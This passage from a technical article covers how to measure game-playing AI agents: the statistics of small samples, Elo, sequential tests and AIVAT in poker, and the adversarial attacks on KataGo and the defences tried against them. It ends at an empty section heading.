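By 2026 the tests had moved on to other tasks, including interception. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes 27 intercepts that the X-62A made over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. This begins to address the objection that the 2020 agents had perfect information. The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Reaching an intercept position is a much narrower task than beating a pilot who is trying to make the agent fail.

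In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying an F-16, one of several ordinary fighters converted for such tests. The next phase concerns combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each side. James Valpiani, the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

### The missing series

Nobody has published a long series of fights in which pilots probe one frozen air-combat agent for weaknesses. Banger had five fights and didn't try something different until the last one. The pilots who flew against the X-62A faced several agents, because the crew switched between them to compare their performance. In Go, by comparison, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make one version of the ring attack work against a newer KataGo.

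A pilot would also have to find a general tactic rather than a fixed sequence of moves. Pope and colleagues found that running the same network on two types of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The agent made 50 decisions a second, so tiny differences quickly added up. Lockheed removed this problem by rounding the numbers, but no pilot can move the controls in exactly the same way twice. A tactic such as dragging the agent towards the ground could work despite these variations.

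Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected trained agents to a simulator that defence organisations already use, so that people can fly with or against them from a mock cockpit. The agents won 80% of simulated battles between teams of ten, against opponents that switched at random between attacking, manoeuvring for position and fleeing. The researchers plan to collect data on how people behave when they fly with or against the agents, but have not reported any.

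Researchers could also train an adversary against a frozen agent. The flight model used in the AlphaDogfight Trials is open source, and a fight lasts no more than five minutes, so this should take far less computing than attacking a Go program. An air force may already have done this in secret, since it would have good reason not to publish a tactic that reliably beats its own aircraft.

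## How many games it takes to measure an agent

Five fights were too few to show how much better Heron's agent was than the pilot. The number of games needed depends on the question. A few hundred can show that one agent is clearly stronger than another, and a few thousand can measure a small difference. No number of ordinary games can show that an agent has no weakness a determined opponent could exploit.

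### The interval around a win rate

Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of winning every game, whatever happened in the others, and wins $k$ games out of $n$. The best single guess at $p$ is $k/n$, but other values could easily have produced the same record. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out the values of $p$ that would make the record too surprising. At its lower end, $p_L$, the agent would have had only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better. At its upper end, $p_U$, it would have had only a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse:

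$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

Over many such series, an interval calculated this way contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

If the agent wins every game, the upper end is 100% and the first equation shrinks to $p_L^n=0.025$. Heron's agent won five out of five, so

$$p_L=0.025^{1/5}\approx 0.48$$

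The pilot could therefore have been a slight favourite in each fight and still have lost all five with some bad luck. A sixth loss would have raised the lower end to 54%.

Shin Jin-seo won two games out of three against KataGo. The equations for the 95% confidence interval become $3p_L^2-2p_L^3=0.025$ and $1-p_U^3=0.025$, which give limits of 9% and 99%. We can learn almost nothing from three games about how often he would win on those terms, so the points he gave back in each game were more informative than the score.

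| Result | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shin against KataGo, with two stones | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Heron's agent against the pilot | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Pelrine against JBXKata005 | 14 of 15 | 68% to 99.8% |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |
| Cyclic adversary against KataGo without search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 99.6% to 100% |

The usual approximate 95% confidence interval, the observed win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is misleading for records like these. For five wins in five fights, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the true win rate is known exactly.

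### Small differences in strength

Between two nearly equal players, the result of a single game is close to a coin toss. If there are no draws, the standard error of a win rate after $n$ games is $0.5/\sqrt n$. Near an even score, one Elo point changes the expected score by about 0.00144. To know the difference in rating to within $m$ points, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5}{0.00144\,m}\right)^2\approx\left(\frac{681}{m}\right)^2$$

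games.

| Margin of error, Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|
| ±50 | 190 |
| ±20 | 1,160 |
| ±10 | 4,600 |
| ±5 | 18,500 |
| ±1 | 464,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a draw between equal players matches the expected score exactly and adds no noise. If half the games are draws, the same margin takes half as many games as it would with no draws.

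Lopsided matches are much less useful for measuring ratings. When one side wins 99% of the games, the win rate is easy to estimate, but a small change in it corresponds to a large change in rating, so a margin of error of ±10 points takes about 117,000 games. This is one reason to rate a very strong program through a chain of opponents, each fairly close in strength to the next.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

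Most changes to a leading chess engine add a few Elo points at best, so its developers would need tens of thousands of games to test each one. They need fewer with a sequential test, in which they check the evidence as it comes in and stop when there is enough.

Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* describes the method. The tester picks two hypotheses, for example that the new version is no stronger than the old one and that it is 5 points stronger. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the win rates under the two hypotheses, each win adds $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ to a running total and each loss adds $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$. Here $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=0.5072$, so a win adds 0.0143 and a loss subtracts 0.0145. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the test accepts the change when the total reaches

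$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.94$$

and rejects it at −2.94.

If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the sequential test takes about 26,000 games on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 52,000. If the new version is 20 points stronger, the sequential test usually finishes after about 4,000 games. It takes longest, around 42,000 games, when the true difference in strength is halfway between the two hypotheses and either answer would be acceptable.

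A tester can't get the same saving by checking an ordinary 95% interval after every game and stopping when it excludes an even score. Even between equal players, luck will eventually make the interval exclude an even score. The sequential test sets its limits further out to allow for constant checking.

Developers of the chess engine Stockfish run such tests on a shared platform called Fishtest. A change normally has to pass once in fast games, with 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and again in games six times as long. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives an example in which developers ran 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slow ones only to rule out a loss of strength from simplifying the code.

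Fishtest also scores games in pairs. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that it uses the five possible scores of a pair, from two losses to two wins, instead of treating each game separately. If both games start from a position that favours White and the engines swap colours, each engine may win once. Scored separately, the two results would look like noise, but scored as a pair they are a 1–1 tie, which is what equal engines should produce. In the fast test, 10,323 of the 19,004 pairs were level. The published counts imply that scoring in pairs cut the variance by 54%, so without it the developers would have needed more than twice as many games for the same precision.

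These tests measure only whether a new version beats the old one. A program could pass a long series of them and still lose to an opponent unlike any of its predecessors, as an agent trained through self-play can.

### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker needs even larger samples because the cards add so much luck. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which professionals consider a huge loss. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) notes that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulated games, the standard deviation of a single hand was about 13 big blinds. Over 80,000 hands, that gives a margin of error of about 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, almost the same as Claudico's loss.

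AIVAT, their method, removes much of this luck by correcting the result of every hand. Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of being a heart. A program estimates that the agent's position will be worth 4 big blinds after a heart and −1 after any other card. Before the card, its average value is

$$0.25\times 4+0.75\times(-1)=0.25$$

If a heart comes, the agent has been lucky by 3.75, and AIVAT subtracts this from its winnings. If another card comes, AIVAT adds 1.25. The corrections average to zero, since $0.25\times(-3.75)+0.75\times 1.25=0$. They would still average to zero if the estimates of 4 and −1 were badly wrong, because the probabilities of the cards are known. Bad estimates make the method less effective but don't bias it, and a player can't look better by adapting to AIVAT.

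AIVAT treats luck in the agent's own random choices in the same way. A good poker player has to bluff at random, and a bluff may come at a lucky moment. Researchers can correct for this if they know the agent's probability for each action. They can also average over all the hands the agent might have held at that point, because the opponent couldn't see its cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

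In simulated no-limit Texas hold'em, the method cut the standard deviation by 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many were enough. The gain was larger for *DeepStack*, whose developers had a good estimate of the value of each position. Its margin of error fell from 0.22 big blinds to 0.04, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 30 times as many hands.

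| Program | Opponents | Sample | Result, thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 4 professionals | 80,000 hands | Lost by 91 |
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 hands | Won by 492 ± 220; with AIVAT, 486 ± 40 |
| Libratus | 4 professionals | 20 days of play | Won |
| Pluribus | 5 people at a time | 10,000 hands | Lost chips, but ahead with AIVAT |

The correction can reverse a player's apparent result. Dmitry Lesnoy won 87 ± 753 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 3,000 hands against DeepStack, but the AIVAT estimate was a loss of 411 ± 138 thousandths per hand.

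This power makes AIVAT easy to abuse. Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* by choosing the estimates of position values after seeing the Pluribus results. They first made all 14 players appear to win by more than 2,000 thousandths per hand, which is impossible because every chip won is lost by someone else. They then produced overwhelming statistical evidence both that the same players were winning and that they were losing. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody has fitted the estimates to the hands under test, so researchers must choose them before seeing those hands. Kim and Sandholm also reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43% by giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates, though this can introduce some bias.

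### Why a good record doesn't bound the worst case

A more precise average is still an average over the opponents in the sample. Suppose an agent plays $n$ games without a loss. If its true loss rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 3,000 games without a loss show, with 95% confidence, that the agent loses at most about one game in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The two-sided interval above is slightly more cautious and gives $3.7/n$.)

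The cap applies only to opponents like those the agent has already met. Let $q_i$ be the share of games in which these opponents enter line of play $i$, and $\ell_i$ the agent's chance of losing there. Ordinary testing estimates the average,

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i$$

while an opponent who can choose the line gets the largest $\ell_i$. If ordinary opponents enter a losing line once in a million games, it adds one millionth to the average. A tester would need about three million games for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. An opponent who knows the line and can force it needs one game.

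KataGo's trouble with rings was probably less rare than that. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. A few thousand games might well have included one, but the tester would have had to notice what was special about it. Even if KataGo had lost every such game, its win rate would have dropped by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and measuring a win rate that precisely takes almost a million games between equal players.

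Two poker programs that play each other evenly can still differ in how much they lose to an attack. In head-to-head play, Slumbot and Act1 finished within 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other, a difference that was not significant. But local best response, the older attack that won 4,020 thousandths per hand from Slumbot, won at most 3,302 from Act1 in the tests that *DeepStack* reports.

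The same attack lost at least 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand to DeepStack. Playing more hands would reduce the margin of error, which comes from the luck of the cards, but it wouldn't show whether a different attack would have done better.

### People learn between games

All these calculations assume that one game doesn't change the odds in the next. Games between a person and a frozen agent break this assumption because the person learns.

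Suppose a player loses 20 games while working out how to exploit an agent, much as Pelrine did with one version of the ring attack, then wins eight of the next ten. The overall record is 8 wins in 30, or 27%, with an exact confidence interval of 12% to 46%. That interval excludes both the player's early win rate of zero and the later rate of 80%. A tester who stopped after 20 games would have given a worse estimate, reporting that the player wins at most 17% of the time, when the player went on to win eight of the next ten games.

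A human opponent can also learn between games. The pilot who fought Heron's agent had changed his tactics by the fifth fight, but the 48% figure is calculated as if all five fights were repeats of the same test.

A report is more useful if it lists each person's games in order and gives the number of attempts before the first win and the win rate afterward. A tester needs many people playing one game each to estimate how an agent does against people who don't know it, and a few people playing many games each to find out whether a person can learn to beat it. OpenAI's public Dota 2 event mixed the two, since some teams played once and others came back after winning.

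Games between programs may also not be independent. If neither side makes random choices, they will play the same game every time, and 1,000 wins will provide no more evidence than one. Varied openings prevent this, but they change which positions the test covers.

### Searching for failures on purpose

A tester can search for cases where an agent fails instead of waiting for them to come up. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two simulated agents this way. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid robot and failed if the robot fell. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the robot's starting posture, but only from those that could come up in normal use.

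The final agent failed so rarely that it provided almost no examples of failure to learn from. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The search then drew a large batch of random starting conditions, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

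| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts to find a failure, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| Typical reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The figures are medians over five agents, so the reductions don't exactly match the rows above them. For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, more than in the agent's entire training. In another comparison, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent never failed during random testing, so the test could not distinguish the safer ones from the rest.

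Directed testing exaggerates how often an agent fails, but the tester can correct for this. Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard and the agent fails in a tenth of those, and it never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. If the tester makes half of 1,000 attempts from hard conditions, the agent will fail about 50 times. Hard conditions are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as a fiftieth, and the estimate is

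$$\frac{50\times\frac{1}{50}}{1000}=0.1\%$$

Random testing would give the same estimate on average, but it would be based on about one failure instead of 50. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions. This was true of the car and the robot, but it may not be true of KataGo, since attacks on its early networks did not transfer well to later ones. A test based on the early networks' losses could have missed the rings. The search also picks only the starting conditions, whereas an opponent in a game can respond to every move, so the closest equivalent for games is to train an adversary.

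### Three definitions of robustness

A trained adversary's win rate depends on how much compute was used to train it and on how much the victim searched. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* accounts for both by defining robustness in three ways.

Human robustness, the standard that KataGo fails when it neglects a ring, can be defined more exactly. An observer who knows everything may pick any moments in a game and hand those decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The agent fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. The observer picks the moments because the person isn't expected to know when the agent is about to blunder. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's tendency to capture stones that are already dead, which happens to defeat some attacks. The standard doesn't depend on win rates, so a single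 reproducible blunder is enough to fail it.

Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that reaches a given win rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. Tseng and colleagues often express it as a share of the victim's training compute. They estimate that training KataGo took 21,681 V100 days, which is more than the minimum Wang and colleagues gave. By the higher estimate, the cyclic adversary reached its 97% win rate with 10% of KataGo's training compute.

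An experiment can only put an upper limit on this kind of robustness, because an attack that needs less compute may always exist. The share can also mislead when the victim took little compute to train. The team's vision transformer took 563 V100 days to train, and the adversary that beat it took 2,632, or 467% as much. That figure makes the transformer look very robust, but it includes 2,223 days spent on the original cyclic adversary, which already existed. Adapting that adversary took only about 409 more days, or 73% of the transformer's own training, so anyone comparing such figures needs to know what the attacker started with.

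Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly an agent overcomes an adversary as the agent searches more. A strong agent with a weakness will usually win more often with more search visits, so the researchers compare its improvement with a baseline, the agent's games against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the agent needs much more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, it isn't using the extra search well. KataGo with 10 million visits should almost never lose to a copy with 512, but it lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary.

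An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an attack may stop working once the victim searches a little longer, so the victim scores well on the third measure, even though the attack relies on the victim making a blunder that no amateur would make.

### A test plan for one agent

Suppose a developer has a Go agent that took 1,000 GPU-days to train and uses 1,000 visits per move, and wants to know both how strong it is and how easy it is to exploit. One reasonable plan would be:

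1. Freeze the agent and write down its settings, the rules, the number of games in each test and the conditions for stopping early. Nobody changes these after seeing results.
2. Play 4,600 games against a reference program of similar strength, in pairs from varied openings with colours swapped. This measures the rating difference to within 10 points, or better if pairing removes much of the noise.
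3. Train a predictor on games that earlier versions of the agent lost from winning positions. Use it to choose 3,000 risky positions from ordinary games, and have the agent play them out. Look at the individual losses as well as the total.
4. Train four adversaries against the frozen agent from different starting points, spending up to 100 GPU-days on each. Save copies after 10, 30 and 100 days. Use one set of games to pick the best copy and 1,000 new games to measure it, because the luckiest of 12 copies will look better than it is.
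5. Play the best adversary against the agent at 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 visits, with 400 games at each setting. Do the same with a copy of the agent fixed at 512 visits. The margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points.
6. Ask ten strong players to play 30 games each, with access to the agent between games and to the adversaries' records. Report every game in order.
7. Take positions just before the agent's decisive mistakes, mix them with ordinary positions, and show them to amateurs who don't know which are which.

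Training the adversaries takes the most resources, up to 40% of what it took to train the agent. Without them, the developer would have a good estimate of the agent's average strength but know very little about its worst case. The ten players can't replace them. Even if all ten lost their first game, the exact 95% confidence interval would allow a win rate of up to 31% for new players, and an exploit could exist even if nobody found one in 30 games.

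Suppose the best adversary, saved after 30 GPU-days of training, wins 620 of its 1,000 new games. Its true win rate is then between about 59% and 65%. An attacker can therefore beat the agent more than half the time using 3% of the compute that trained the agent, or less if a more efficient attack exists. If amateurs avoid the mistakes that lose the agent those games, it also fails the human standard, however high its rating in step 2.

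If the adversary instead wins none of the 1,000 games, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its win rate. The developer can report that four attempts with this method and budget failed. An attacker with a different method, or with 200 GPU-days, might still succeed.

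## Whether training on the attacks closes the weakness

A developer whose agent loses to a trained adversary can train the agent on the games it lost. This method, adversarial training, had mixed results with the simulated robots. The retrained runner resisted the first adversary but lost to new ones. Defence should be easier in Go. As *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out, Go programs are already far stronger than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Perfect play would also be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit, so strength and robustness don't inherently conflict.

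Tseng and colleagues tested three defences on Go programs. The defended programs nearly always beat the original ring adversary. But each lost many games to an adaptive attack, meaning one developed after the defence was in place.

### Starting games from ring positions

The simplest defence is to start some self-play games from ring positions, which KataGo's developers began doing in December 2022. KataGo plays both sides, so if one copy fails to defend its ring, the other can capture it, and the result corrects the value head. The first positions were written by hand, based on the original adversary's games. The developers added more as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share of games starting from these positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

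Networks trained this way stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended KataGo. This extra training used 8% as much compute as the defence and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, with only a slight change to its strategy.

The 92% probably comes from games in which KataGo searched relatively little, because the adversaries won less often when it searched more. After five months of practice on rings, KataGo lost 47% of its games to a retrained adversary at 4,096 visits. After a year of practice, the December 2023 network lost to another adversary in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu, KataGo's developer, added positions from the newest attacks in February 2024. The team retrained an adversary again, and it beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games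 at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

These rising win rates don't mean that the practice made KataGo worse, since the adversaries differed and had trained for different lengths of time. But reviving the attack still took little compute. The last adversary took 3,671 V100 days to train, about 9% of what the May 2024 network took, and 3,378 of those days had gone into the older adversary it started from. Adapting that older adversary took about 293 days, or 0.7% of the network's training compute.

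According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network built a pattern of stones inside KataGo's ring that the team calls a double cut. In one game, KataGo used 65,536 visits and had outlined its ring by about move 65. It could still have saved the ring at move 210, but it lost the ring at move 217 and the game by 128.5 points.

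The adversary that beat the May 2024 network made its rings longer and larger. It also connected its surrounding stones so that they had more liberties, which may have forced KataGo to look further ahead to see the danger. In one game, KataGo's move 198 closed the ring and made the capture unavoidable.

### The gift attack

To look for attacks that didn't use rings, the team trained another adversary, starting from a version of the original saved before it had learned to attack rings. After training with 6% as much compute as the December 2023 network, the new adversary won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits. The team estimates that the network is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

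This adversary used the gift attack that Pelrine later copied, in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't legally recapture. In a sample game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it needlessly offered two stones, and it kept making similar offers, which did no harm at first. Then the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, and KataGo's next gift there, at move 344, brought a dead group back to life. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

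The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with the rule that forbids the recapture, and its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal. The gift would have gained nothing even without that rule. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the version of the repetition rule.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, Wu writes that the network may have learned that the shape is always harmless, because the version of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions and similar shapes come up in ordinary games where the sacrifice is harmless. Another commenter, gwern, had suggested that the new attacks pushed the disaster too far ahead for the search to find. Wu replies that the gift attack works differently, because the disaster is only two or three moves away. This is also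 why extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the misjudgement of rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could only add positions that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training the victim and training the adversary. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary, and each round had two stages:

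1. Train KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it. Stop when the adversary wins most of its games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its compute budget.

The team used a far higher share of adversarial games than KataGo's own training did because they were willing to give up some strength in ordinary play. An agent also learns less per game from complete games against an adversary than from carefully chosen positions, but complete games don't require anyone to write the positions.

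In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely won all of them, even though the adversary was otherwise a very poor Go player. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from every round. Forgetting, which makes simple self-play cycle through the same strategies, was therefore not why this method failed.

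After the ninth round, the team trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as the victim's. It attacked rings built around a very small group, often a diamond of four stones. People find this no harder to defend against than the earlier versions.

An outside attacker wouldn't have access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, so the team also trained two adversaries that had never played them. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes both attacks, which again targeted rings:

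- The atari adversary started from the same early version as the one that learned the gift attack. It often left its own stones in atari, meaning that KataGo could capture them on the next move. It also got KataGo to build the ring from pairs of stones with a gap between them, normally an efficient and well-connected shape. When it threatened to split the pairs, KataGo filled the gaps and used up the ring's last liberties.
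- The stalling adversary started from the finished ring adversary. It passed on its first few turns, and in one sample game it placed no stone until move 9. The team isn't sure why this helped. A different KataGo setting would let the program answer a pass with a pass and win at once, but the team expects that training against that setting would have produced some other attack.

The atari adversary won 81% of games and the stalling adversary 91.5% when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but they won only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. Training these adversaries further hardly helped. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts too. Nine rounds of training had therefore made KataGo harder to attack when it searched deeply, though the adversary from the final round shows that attacks at that depth were still possible.

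### Changing the network

Tseng and colleagues' third defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They trained a 16-layer transformer only on games against itself, so it couldn't have learned the mistake from a convolutional program's games. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimated rating at 32,768 visits was 3,877, comparable to the ratings of the strongest professionals.

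The original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits, usually by building small groups inside the ring and crowding the rest of the board with stones. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. So convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake.

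Combining convolutional and transformer networks may reduce the error. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) inserted transformer layers at intervals in a convolutional network. They trained this hybrid and a purely convolutional network on the same million games by strong human players, then tested both on 24 games that Wang's team had published. The hybrid's average squared error in recognising rings was 1.07, against 2.58 for the convolutional network. The adversary's "attack probability" fell from 70.44% to 23.91%.

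The hybrid also played better, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. Both had learned from the same data, so a network's design seems to affect how badly it misjudges rings. But recorded games cannot adapt to the network being tested, and KataGo's 2023 networks would also have looked safe if the team had tested them only against the original adversary.

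### What the defences gained and cost

The table shows how often adversaries won at three levels of search. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
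| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with double cut | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final round's adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

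The undefended KataGo still lost 72% of its games with 10 million visits per move, while every version that had practised on rings lost a smaller share with 65,536. This matters in practice because a home computer can run tens of thousands of visits per move but not 10 million. Old attacks also stopped working, so a person who had memorised the original ring trick could no longer rely on it.

The nine rounds of training made KataGo weaker in normal play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against the version that had been through all nine, a difference of about 115 Elo points. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early had lowered its rating by only about 30 points. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while being trained on ring positions, but those positions were a tiny part of their training. Nobody has separated any loss of strength caused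 by the ring positions from the gains made by the rest of the training.

A network with limited size and limited training can face a trade-off between handling rings and playing ordinary positions well, even though perfect play involves none. Training games spent on rings leave fewer for ordinary positions.

### Why learning one ring doesn't teach the others

KataGo seems to learn much less from each example than a person, who can usually defend the next ring after understanding why one is in danger. The final round's adversary and the one before it both attacked rings in ways that differed only slightly to a person, but defending against one didn't teach KataGo to defend against the other.

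Wu thinks there are too many kinds of ring for KataGo to learn them one at a time. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he lists some of the ways they vary. The ring may be small or large, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring's owner may be racing to capture the stones around it, trying to make eyes, or both.

A rough count shows how fast these possibilities multiply. With three sizes of ring, three kinds of eye, three states for the inner group and three kinds of fight, there are 81 combinations. If the ring, the inner group and the surrounding stones can each have between one and five liberties, there are

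$$81\times 5^3=10{,}125$$

Many of these attacks would need the same response, and a player who understood liberties and eyes could work out how to answer the rest. A network that has learned only rules of thumb for ordinary groups may have to correct those rules one case at a time.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of such a rule. An eye usually fails if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, because the stones around it aren't properly connected and the owner may have to fill it. If the group forms a ring, though, the stones around an eye can connect through the rest of the ring. Two eyes that both look false can then keep the whole group alive, in a shape players call a two-headed dragon. Wu says this shape confuses people at first too, but most understand it soon after somebody explains it.

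Tseng and colleagues also blame a lack of variety in training. Adversarial training adds an opponent that doesn't share KataGo's weaknesses, but that opponent uses only one strategy at a time. Once an adversary has found a ring that works, its training does little to push it toward others, so nine rounds may have produced only a few kinds of attack.

The two explanations are compatible. KataGo generalised too badly to learn from a few kinds of ring. It could still have succeeded if it had seen nearly all of them, but its training included too few.

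### Whether the defences were too small

The defences might have failed only because too little effort went into them. KataGo's developers gave less than 1% of self-play games to ring positions. The nine rounds of defence also used little compute. The adversary's nine rounds of training took about 5,100 V100 days, 18 times as much compute as the defences, so KataGo's side must have taken roughly 280 V100 days, just over 1% of its original training. That training still made KataGo much harder for new adversaries to beat at 4,096 visits.

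KataGo can also learn unusual positions when its training concentrates on them. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a famous whole-board problem from the early 1700s, number 120 in the Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture immediately, but capturing it too early loses a larger fight. Ordinary Go programs judge this very badly. Wu trained a copy of KataGo on games that all started from the problem, and about halfway through the week of training it began to find moves he hadn't seen in human analysis.

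But that network had to learn only one starting position, and an adversary can choose among thousands of rings. Over the nine rounds, finding each new attack took an average of about 570 V100 days. At that rate, finding 1,000 would take 570,000 V100 days, or 26 times as much compute as KataGo's original training. People can write ring positions with much less compute, but they have to think of the positions first.

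Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest generating attacks more efficiently and making the victim learn more from each one. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, as in PSRO, though the Street Fighter experiments give little reason to expect this alone would be enough. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while people use it. Attackers would then have to find and exploit a weakness before the victim learned to defend against it, just as they would against a human player.

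More adversarial training would probably help, and the results so far don't show that a large enough programme must fail. But the defended versions of KataGo did very well against earlier adversaries and badly against new ones, so beating a known adversary is a poor sign that an agent is ready for the next.

### What a proof could guarantee

A provable defence would limit what any attacker could win, including attackers nobody has trained yet. Wenbo Guo and colleagues proposed PATROL in 2023 for two-player games. It aims for such a limit by training an agent towards a Nash equilibrium, where its exploitability would be zero.

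Such a guarantee is weaker in Go than it may sound. There are no draws, so with perfect play one colour always wins. A perfect agent could still lose every game with the other colour to an equally perfect opponent. Its guaranteed share of wins, averaged over both colours, is therefore 50%. If an agent falls short of equilibrium by $\varepsilon$, its guaranteed share is

$$\tfrac12-\varepsilon$$

KataGo won 2.7% of games against the original ring adversary at 4,096 visits. If the two sides played each colour equally often, $\varepsilon$ was at least $0.5-0.027=0.473$, close to the maximum of 0.5.

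The May 2024 network lost 56% of games to its adversary at 65,536 visits, so by the same calculation its $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.06. The network from the nine rounds lost only 42% at that setting. A perfect player could lose that many, so the result doesn't show that the network's $\varepsilon$ was above zero. The losses are still evidence of a weakness, because they came from blunders that an amateur could have avoided.

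The main difficulty is proving that $\varepsilon$ is small. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. An upper bound requires the best response, which nobody can calculate for Go. A theorem about the equilibrium also doesn't show how close a particular training run has come to it. Provable methods are more useful in games small enough to check the result.

### KataGo's defences in 2026

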